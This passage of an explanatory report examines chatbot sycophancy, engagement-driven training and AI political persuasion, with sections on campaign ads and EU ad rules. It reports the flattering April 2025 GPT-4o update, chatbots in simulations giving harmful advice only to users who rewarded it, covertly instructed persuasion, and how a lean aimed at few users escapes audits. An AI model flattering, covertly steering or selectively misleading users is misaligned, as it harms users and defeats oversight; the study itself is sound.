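Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on chat length. Models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened chats by about 10%.

All these metrics measure use of the app, so they can't show whether the people who stayed were better off. Irvine and colleagues planned to repeatedly retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations. Meta later ran such a cycle for its own chat characters.

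### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant. That month, the company updated GPT-4o, the model most of them got by default. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

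The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

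A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the novelist from the first section asks about a first chapter, and training scores each answer by

total = main reward + *w* × thumbs-up score.

In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs-up, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score is added with a weight *w* of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.90 to 0.78. If *w* is 0.6, the gushing answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10, even though its main reward is still lower. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

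Before release, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague concern and released the update.

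The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the clearest public case of a message-testing pipeline selecting a chatbot that its owner then rejected. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. The ratings are a plausible cause, since the same incentive made chatbots encourage harmful behavior in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but memory may also have contributed in some cases.

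OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment.

### Return rates and the testers' doubts

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, though the company's own accounts barely mention it. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, one version, called HH, stood out because users preferred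 its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Approval and engagement often diverge, but both favored this sycophantic model.

The two sources differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the company would then have had a more specific warning than a vague feeling.

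Returning to the earlier version also solved less than OpenAI's accounts suggest. That version, from March, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding, and it remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused a crisis, because some of ChatGPT's many users would have had one anyway.

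The replacement, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The loudest complaints had shifted from too much flattery in April 2025 to too little, so a company that listens only to its most vocal users could be pushed in either direction.

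### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how flattery affects people. GPT-4o's users were not part of such an experiment.

The researchers first measured how often replies from 11 models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models' replies did so 49% more often than people's did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models' replies supported them 51% of the time.

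In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a model that approved of their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half got one that disapproved. People who talked to the approving model gave different answers afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Question | Difference from the disapproving model |
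|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +0.61 |

They also trusted the approving model more. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgment were larger.

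Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor an AI label protected participants. Their judgments were similar when replies had a warm, human tone. They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when told the same reply came from a human, but the reply influenced their views of the conflict just as much.

The study's main weakness is that it had no neutral model and no group that thought about the conflict alone, so the results could come partly from the disapproving model making people more willing to apologize. In the live chats, the chatbot heard only one side and nobody had established who was at fault, so a person who became less willing to apologize may sometimes have been right. Still, people rated a model more highly for taking their side, which is a problem because a company that trains on those ratings would get more of the same behavior.

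### Political views and everyday decisions

Sycophancy could also make political views more extreme. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with chatbots that validated people's opinions made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged those opinions had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. Attitudes changed because the chatbots presented one-sided facts, whereas people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, so in principle a chatbot could stay friendly while giving more balanced facts.

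However, standard models, without instructions to flatter or disagree, had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports this null result in its review of earlier work, and its own experiment also provides contrary evidence. In that experiment, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

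The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the two groups to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than people who decided alone.

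Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than people who used it less often, as one would expect if experience teaches users what to discount.

The experiments make different comparisons, which can change their results. Suppose a person is 60% sure of an opinion and would be 58% sure after talking to an ordinary chatbot, 65% after a flattering one and 50% after a critical one. A study comparing the flattering chatbot with the critical one would find that sycophancy raises certainty by 15 percentage points, while one comparing the ordinary chatbot with no conversation would find a fall of two points. The topic also matters, since people have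 less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a quarrel with a friend.

Users also seem to like flattery only up to a point. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, got a compatible result with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth got no such instruction. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day workweek, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

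People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. The versions didn't differ significantly in how many people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so moderate differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

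These results suggest that training on ratings would push a blunt model toward agreement, but would only make it more flattering up to a point. Current models may already be near the level of flattery that users like best. Relying on that limit is risky, though, because test users preferred the HH version of GPT-4o to less flattering versions.

### How sycophantic models are in late 2026

Leading models are still sycophantic, though the measured extent depends on the test. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in conversations with simulated users. The right response was to withhold agreement or praise in 390 scenarios and to support the user in the other 110. Without special instructions, failure rates in the 390 scenarios ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five models failed about half the time or more.

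A simple instruction to put accuracy first made a large difference, but it also made the models colder:

| Model | Too sycophantic | With the accuracy instruction | Too cold | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

Repeating the test changed the sycophancy rates by only 3 to 5 points, so the instruction's effect isn't noise. Developers could evidently make these models much less sycophantic with almost no extra computing, but some users would then get criticism when they needed comfort. Anthropic reports a milder version of this trade-off, in which its Claude Sonnet 5 model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging or moralizing ones.

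*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured only how often 17 models reversed their position on a topic. Gemini 3 Flash reversed least often, at 5.3%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, reversed most often, at 55.7%. More capable models tended to reverse less often. Gemini 3 Flash is an older relative of the model that did worst on *FIGS*, so a good score on one kind of sycophancy, such as abandoning a position on a policy, is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, such as praising a bad business plan.

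Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, and newer models were neither more nor less sycophantic than older ones. If competition for users were steadily increasing flattery, the newer models should have been at least somewhat more sycophantic, at least in their first replies.

### The case for using users' reactions

Developers have good reasons to keep using user feedback. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals problems its own evaluations miss. After the April update, for example, users noticed within a day what the release tests had missed. On Chai, too, complaints were more useful than praise. A chatbot company also can't write test questions for everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask, in every culture and language.

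Feedback can also correct a model that is too harsh. If people find an accurate assistant disrespectful, as Naveed and Fain's participants did, some will stop using it and lose the benefit of its accuracy. A company that trained only against sycophancy might not notice this unless it asked users. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose between several personalities. This choice could satisfy both the people who missed GPT-4o and those who found it unbearable, but it could also let users choose constant praise if they want it.

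Users' reactions are least informative about accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they didn't, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with winning people over. Because users can soon try out a recipe or a piece of code, their ratings of these are better training data than their ratings of medical or political answers.

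### Time spent, return visits and advertising

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is a different target from time spent, because a user who gets a spreadsheet fixed in one minute and returns with another question the next day adds a return visit but little time. OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which would make little sense if it were trying to maximize time spent.

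But people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A rise in daily use therefore isn't good evidence that users are doing well. The study doesn't show that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

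Advertising strengthens the incentive to keep people talking. Suppose each message costs a company one cent in computing. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, the company has $17 left after 300 messages and $14 after 600. If the chatbot is instead free and shows an advertisement worth 20 cents after every tenth message, the company earns $6 from 300 messages and keeps $3 after computing costs. With 600 messages, it keeps $6.

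The prices are invented, and the contrast is less sharp in practice. A subscriber who rarely uses a chatbot may cancel, so subscriptions also reward companies for bringing people back. An advertiser may pay more for one question about mattresses than for an hour of small talk, which also gives the company a reason to steer the answer toward the advertiser's mattress. Keeping paid messages separate from the chatbot's own answers would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't remove the incentive for longer conversations. A company could weaken that incentive by leaving advertising revenue and session length out of its training rewards and the tests it uses to choose between models. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because a model chosen for return visits may look much the same as one chosen for helpfulness.

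## Where chatbots differ from tested advertisements

In survey experiments, chatbots change more minds than advertisements do, so the record of message testing may understate how much language models could shift public opinion. However, researchers pay participants in those experiments to talk with the chatbot, and most voters may never have a similar conversation.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

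In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models of 2025 on 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about either in-state college tuition for immigrants who are in the United States illegally or a rise in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In the first of two experiments, some participants instead watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the tuition policy, and others saw nothing political.

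The video raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots in that experiment raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the increase and moved opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the ad on that issue with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier study for differences between the two samples.

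The direct comparison covers one issue and four models. The three newest models appeared only in the second experiment, which had no ad. The chatbots also wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while an advocate speaking at a normal pace says about 75 to 150 words in 30 to 60 seconds, so some of the chatbots' advantage could come from length alone. Still, an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between ads and an older Claude model, so newer models are probably more persuasive than older ones.

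In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view:

| Model | Arguing for the policy (points) | Arguing against it (points) | Combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

The gaps between adjacent rows in this table could easily be due to chance. The gap between Claude and Grok is more reliable, since a Claude model also came first and Grok last in the first experiment.

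Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence, the instruction that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, gave no overall advantage here. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Chen, Kalla and Le also had a language model rate the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion, and rebutting them with smaller ones. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with either. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may urge action because the person already seems convinced. As with the ads in Swayable's archive, no technique seems to stay effective, so a developer who wanted a persuasive chatbot would probably have to test each new model.

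*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarizes a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of ads that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. During the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots produced shifts of about 10 points.

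Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the ad figures come from studies with different participants and settings, so "four times" is a rough comparison. Bailey and Torres call the effects durable but don't give a figure. If they faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 1.5 of the 3.9 points would remain after a month.

### One conversation against eight weeks of hints

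The effect of any message on a population depends on how many people it reaches:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached.

A survey experiment sets the first term close to 100%. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both terms under more ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks. Another got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly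 persuasive conversation about the policy in the final survey.

The eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints would produce a shift of 1 percentage point and the conversation a shift of 21. The estimate for the hints is barely distinguishable from zero; its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.069.

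The secret instructions rarely had a chance to work. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. The team had chosen basic income because it fits into many everyday topics; abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

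Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 per person reached, which is still only a fifth of 0.36. The rest arises because a hint is a much weaker message than a debate. The sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words in the typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings got more than twice as many hints as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

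A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues did. They deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade. On the other hand, they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue that few people have firm views on.

People sometimes raise politics with chatbots themselves. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for most of them, but somebody who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is probably undecided, and has requested the kind of conversation that persuades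 people in surveys.

### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can't rely on voters to bring up their candidates, so in 2026 some started the conversation by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a person writes and sends the first text and a chatbot takes over if the recipient replies. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" says his campaign adopted the method so that voters would feel listened to. The software can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use in its next messages.

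One vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It said 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If Dana Reyes texted all 300,000 voters in her district, these rates would give her between 1,500 and 6,000 long conversations. If each one raised the person's chance of voting for her by 3.9 points, and the effect lasted until election day, she would gain between about 60 and 230 votes. That is fewer than the 375 she would gain if ordinary contact with every voter changed one mind in 800. The people who reply may also be mostly supporters, or opponents who want an argument.

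Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads by May. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million behind them (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). The count had reached 220 by mid-October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 80% to 90% of the ads, depending on the count.

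These figures measure the use of AI to make pictures and video, not the use of models trained to persuade. Many of the ads relied on humor and exaggeration, such as one in which a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles appeared as Batman (Amos, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, 2026). Some campaigns may have gone further. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were using Aaru, a company whose simulated voters can predict how people will respond to an ad.

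Republicans then suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates opponents imitated most often in fake videos, won the Senate race in Texas. Such videos therefore don't reliably make a candidate lose. But his win doesn't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how he would have done without them. Similarly, Republicans made most of the AI ads, and they might have done even worse with ordinary ones.

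Research on consumers doesn't settle the matter either. A study in Greenwood (2026), *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, found that people tend to prefer ads made by humans, but it measured approval, not persuasion. To measure the effect on votes, a campaign would have to randomly assign a very large number of areas to either an AI-made ad or a conventional ad with the same message.

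### Rival ads cancel, but a shared chatbot has no rival

Opposing campaigns reach many of the same voters, so each cancels much of the other's effect. If Reyes's best ad moves voters 1.74 points toward her and her opponent's moves them 1.5 points the other way, her net gain is 0.24 points. A popular chatbot may serve more than a billion people, and no opponent can reply within the conversation. If the chatbot leans one way, the effect adds up across users.

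Even a tiny lean could then matter. Suppose 60% of the voters in Reyes's district use the same chatbot, and it shifts 1% of them toward her opponent, as the secret instructions did in the hypothetical vote on basic income. That is 1,800 votes, enough to decide a close House race. The 1% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and it comes from an issue the researchers picked because opinions on it are easy to change. The effect would probably be smaller in a contest between two parties people already know.

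Users can notice a chatbot's lean and go elsewhere. Velez and colleagues found some sign of this even with their restrained chatbot. After eight weeks, its users rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. The researchers conclude that manipulation would hurt a company commercially, but the harm looks small. The chatbot's users trusted it as much as the control group trusted theirs and sent about as many messages, although they might have sent fewer if they had not been paid.

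Distrust can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Everyone talked to the same version of ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them without inventing evidence. Beforehand, the researchers randomly gave people no warning, a general warning that AI can be biased, or one of two warnings that ChatGPT leans toward the party they oppose. The stronger of the two party warnings also described the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

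| Warning | Average drop in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made no difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning. People who got the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

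The experiment supports the idea that distrust limits persuasion, but nearly three quarters of the effect remained after a pointed warning immediately before the conversation. Real users would get such warnings less often and might have forgotten them by the time they used the chatbot. The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not they were fair. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both are true, so DiGiuseppe and Robison could make the same chatbot look hostile to either party. The warnings made people less persuaded by arguments that most economists accept, and a politician could use the same method to discredit a chatbot that gives accurate answers.

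Many people also start out with little suspicion of chatbots, though they would be suspicious of an ad from Reyes's opponent. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and were therefore less resistant to opposing views.

Switching to another chatbot protects users from a political slant only if the new one doesn't share it. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite several studies that found a left-wing slant in language models' answers on American politics, so switching may change little. If the leading models come to differ, people may choose the one that agrees with them, since Rathje's participants considered chatbots unbiased when the chatbots validated their opinions. The market might then resemble partisan cable television, with less risk that one slant reaches the whole electorate but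 more risk that each side hears only its own views.

### Public ads and private conversations

Anybody can record an ad and show it to a journalist. The Wesleyan Media Project found AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching the ads. That was possible because thousands of people saw the same video. The project still missed some, because no federal rule requires a label and 69% of the ads it had found by September had no label. A recording also doesn't show which tests the ad won or whom the campaign targeted.

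A chatbot writes something different for each user, and usually only the user and the company have a copy. People can share screenshots, but one odd answer could be an accident, and a bias may show up only across thousands of conversations that no outsider can compare. Campaign chatbots are somewhat easier to observe because the texts stay on voters' phones, but vendors told NPR that their clients would rather not discuss the chatbots in public.

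Velez and colleagues reply that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can catch it by regularly asking it the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. If a chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, as in their experiment, an auditor would have a 97% chance of seeing it do so at least once in 100 test conversations. The auditor would then need to compare its answers with those of an earlier version or a rival, because a chatbot can mention basic income for innocent reasons.

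An audit works less well if the chatbot treats people differently. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to only the 2% of users who rewarded it. If a political lean also appeared for only 2% of users, an auditor posing as randomly chosen users would have about a 7% chance of seeing it in 100 conversations, and would need about 4,400 for a 95% chance. The chatbot may also treat users differently based on months of stored conversations, which are hard to fake. Audits are therefore less likely to catch a lean aimed at a small group than one that applies to everyone, which is also the kind that could move the most votes.

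### Influence that nobody chose

Reyes decides what her campaign wants to achieve, and someone on her staff approves each ad. When a company secretly instructs its chatbot to favor a policy, someone has also chosen the message. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that companies will steer their users. But a model trained on users' approval may influence people without anyone choosing a message. Its developer chooses a metric, and training shapes the model's political tendencies along with the rest of its behavior.

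Training a chatbot on users' approval probably discourages open campaigning. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages from some of the covert conversations and had the chatbot answer them again, this time with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Training on approval would therefore tend to remove the lectures that work best in surveys, but it might not remove a passing remark that users don't mind. The comparison had no neutral replies, so it can't show whether such training would make a chatbot add remarks of its own.

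Training for approval also pushes different users in different directions. If a chatbot tells Ruth, a loyal Democrat, that her views are sound and tells Carl, a loyal Republican, the same about his, both may become more certain, but the election result doesn't change. In Rathje's experiments, chatbots instructed to flatter made people more certain of their views, while ordinary ones didn't. A model trained mainly to please is therefore unlikely to push a billion people in the same political direction.

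A shared lean is more likely to come from the text a model learned from or the tastes of the people who rated its answers. It could also arise because models argue one side better than the other. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, all four models changed people's views more when they argued for the two policies, the more liberal side, than when they argued against them. The models may argue that side better, but the audiences also differed, since opponents of a policy heard the case for it and supporters heard the case against. If the difference comes from the models, a company that gave both parties' campaigns the same chatbot on the same terms would still help one of them more.

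A company that never measures such a lean in its chatbot's answers won't know about it, and users can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone intended it. To find out, an outsider would need the chatbot's instructions and a record of what the company rewarded in training.

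## Which rules on political advertising changed conduct

Political ads are easier to investigate than chatbot training, because Facebook has published an archive of them since 2018 and the European Union now requires large platforms to keep one. Outsiders can't look up what a company rewarded when it trained its chatbot. The EU has also restricted how political ads are targeted, and some platforms have stopped selling them. Some of these measures changed what advertisers and platforms did much more than others.

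### What Facebook's archive records

Facebook opened its Ad Library, a searchable archive of political ads, in May 2018. As *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* describes it, the library shows each ad's content, who paid for it, roughly how much they spent and what kinds of people saw it. Suppose Dana Reyes's staff test ten videos in a survey, use an uplift score to pick 40,000 voters, and show those voters the winner on Facebook:

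| Part of the campaign | What the archive shows |
|---|---|
| The nine losing videos | Nothing, unless they also ran as ads |
| The results of the survey test | Nothing |
| The uplift score behind the list of voters | Nothing, though since 2022 there has been a summary of each advertiser's targeting settings |
| The winning video | The full video |
| Cost and audience | A range for the spending, with the viewers' regions and demographics |

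A journalist can therefore see what Reyes told voters, but not what else she considered telling them or why she chose these 40,000.

The archive also depends on advertisers declaring their political ads, and Facebook's software looks for those who don't. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues measured how well this worked between July 2020 and February 2021 (*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, 2022). They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad, and checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had since marked it as political.

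Advertisers had declared about 98% of the 4.2 million ads that Facebook listed as political. Facebook caught 72,678 undeclared ads that were already running, but missed 116,963 from pages that were clearly political. When the researchers examined 300 of the ads it caught in the United States, they judged 55% not to be political and couldn't agree on another 23%, so Facebook was clearly right about only one in five. Among clearly political pages, the share of ads it missed ranged from 0.85% in the United States to as much as 45% elsewhere.

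Facebook's ad library keeps declared political ads for seven years, but an undeclared one that Facebook misses disappears when it stops running. The archive is therefore least complete for advertisers who want to avoid scrutiny.

Some evidence suggests that the rules changed advertisers' behavior. An earlier study found that Facebook caught 9.7% of political ads running without a declaration between May 2018 and June 2019. In Le Pochat's later audit, the figure was 1.7%. Advertisers had probably learned to declare their ads, although Facebook may also have been blocking more undeclared ads before they ran, or catching fewer afterwards.

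Stricter enforcement would also risk blocking ads that have nothing to do with elections. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), six people tried to place 238 such ads on Facebook, including ads for national parks and Veterans Day events. Facebook wrongly blocked ten of them. Google blocked none of the ads the team placed there, which could mean that it was more accurate or that it was barely enforcing its policy.

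### The EU's fine against X

Facebook created its ad archive voluntarily, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable archive of all the ads they show. The European Commission issued the first fine under the act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for a deficient ad archive, misleading "verified" checkmarks and obstructing researchers.

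The Commission didn't publish its decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes what investigators found. Users had to name an advertiser and a single country before they could search, so they couldn't discover a campaign they didn't already know about. Each report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the search tool made the user's browser check for results 100 times, at two seconds a check. At that speed, checking 500 advertisers in all 27 EU countries would take a month of continuous waiting. The archive also contained only 58% of the ads that a sample of French users saw in 2023 and 2024.

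X challenged the fine in court in February 2026, Agence Europe reported. X also promised better search, faster responses and automated access for researchers. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months from July 16, until January 2027, to carry this out, followed by an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. So far, the fine has resulted in a set of promises. Repeating the French comparison would be a simple way to check whether X has kept its promise about the archive.

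### Consent before targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It allows advertisers and platforms to use personal data to target or deliver an online political ad only under three conditions:

- They collected the data from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
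- They don't use sensitive data, such as political opinions, ethnic origin or religion, to profile people.

If Reyes were running in Europe, these conditions would rule out most of her audience model. Her voter file would fail the first condition because the state collected it. Her support scores predict people's political opinions, so she couldn't use them to target ads even with consent. The rule also covers the platform's ad delivery software.

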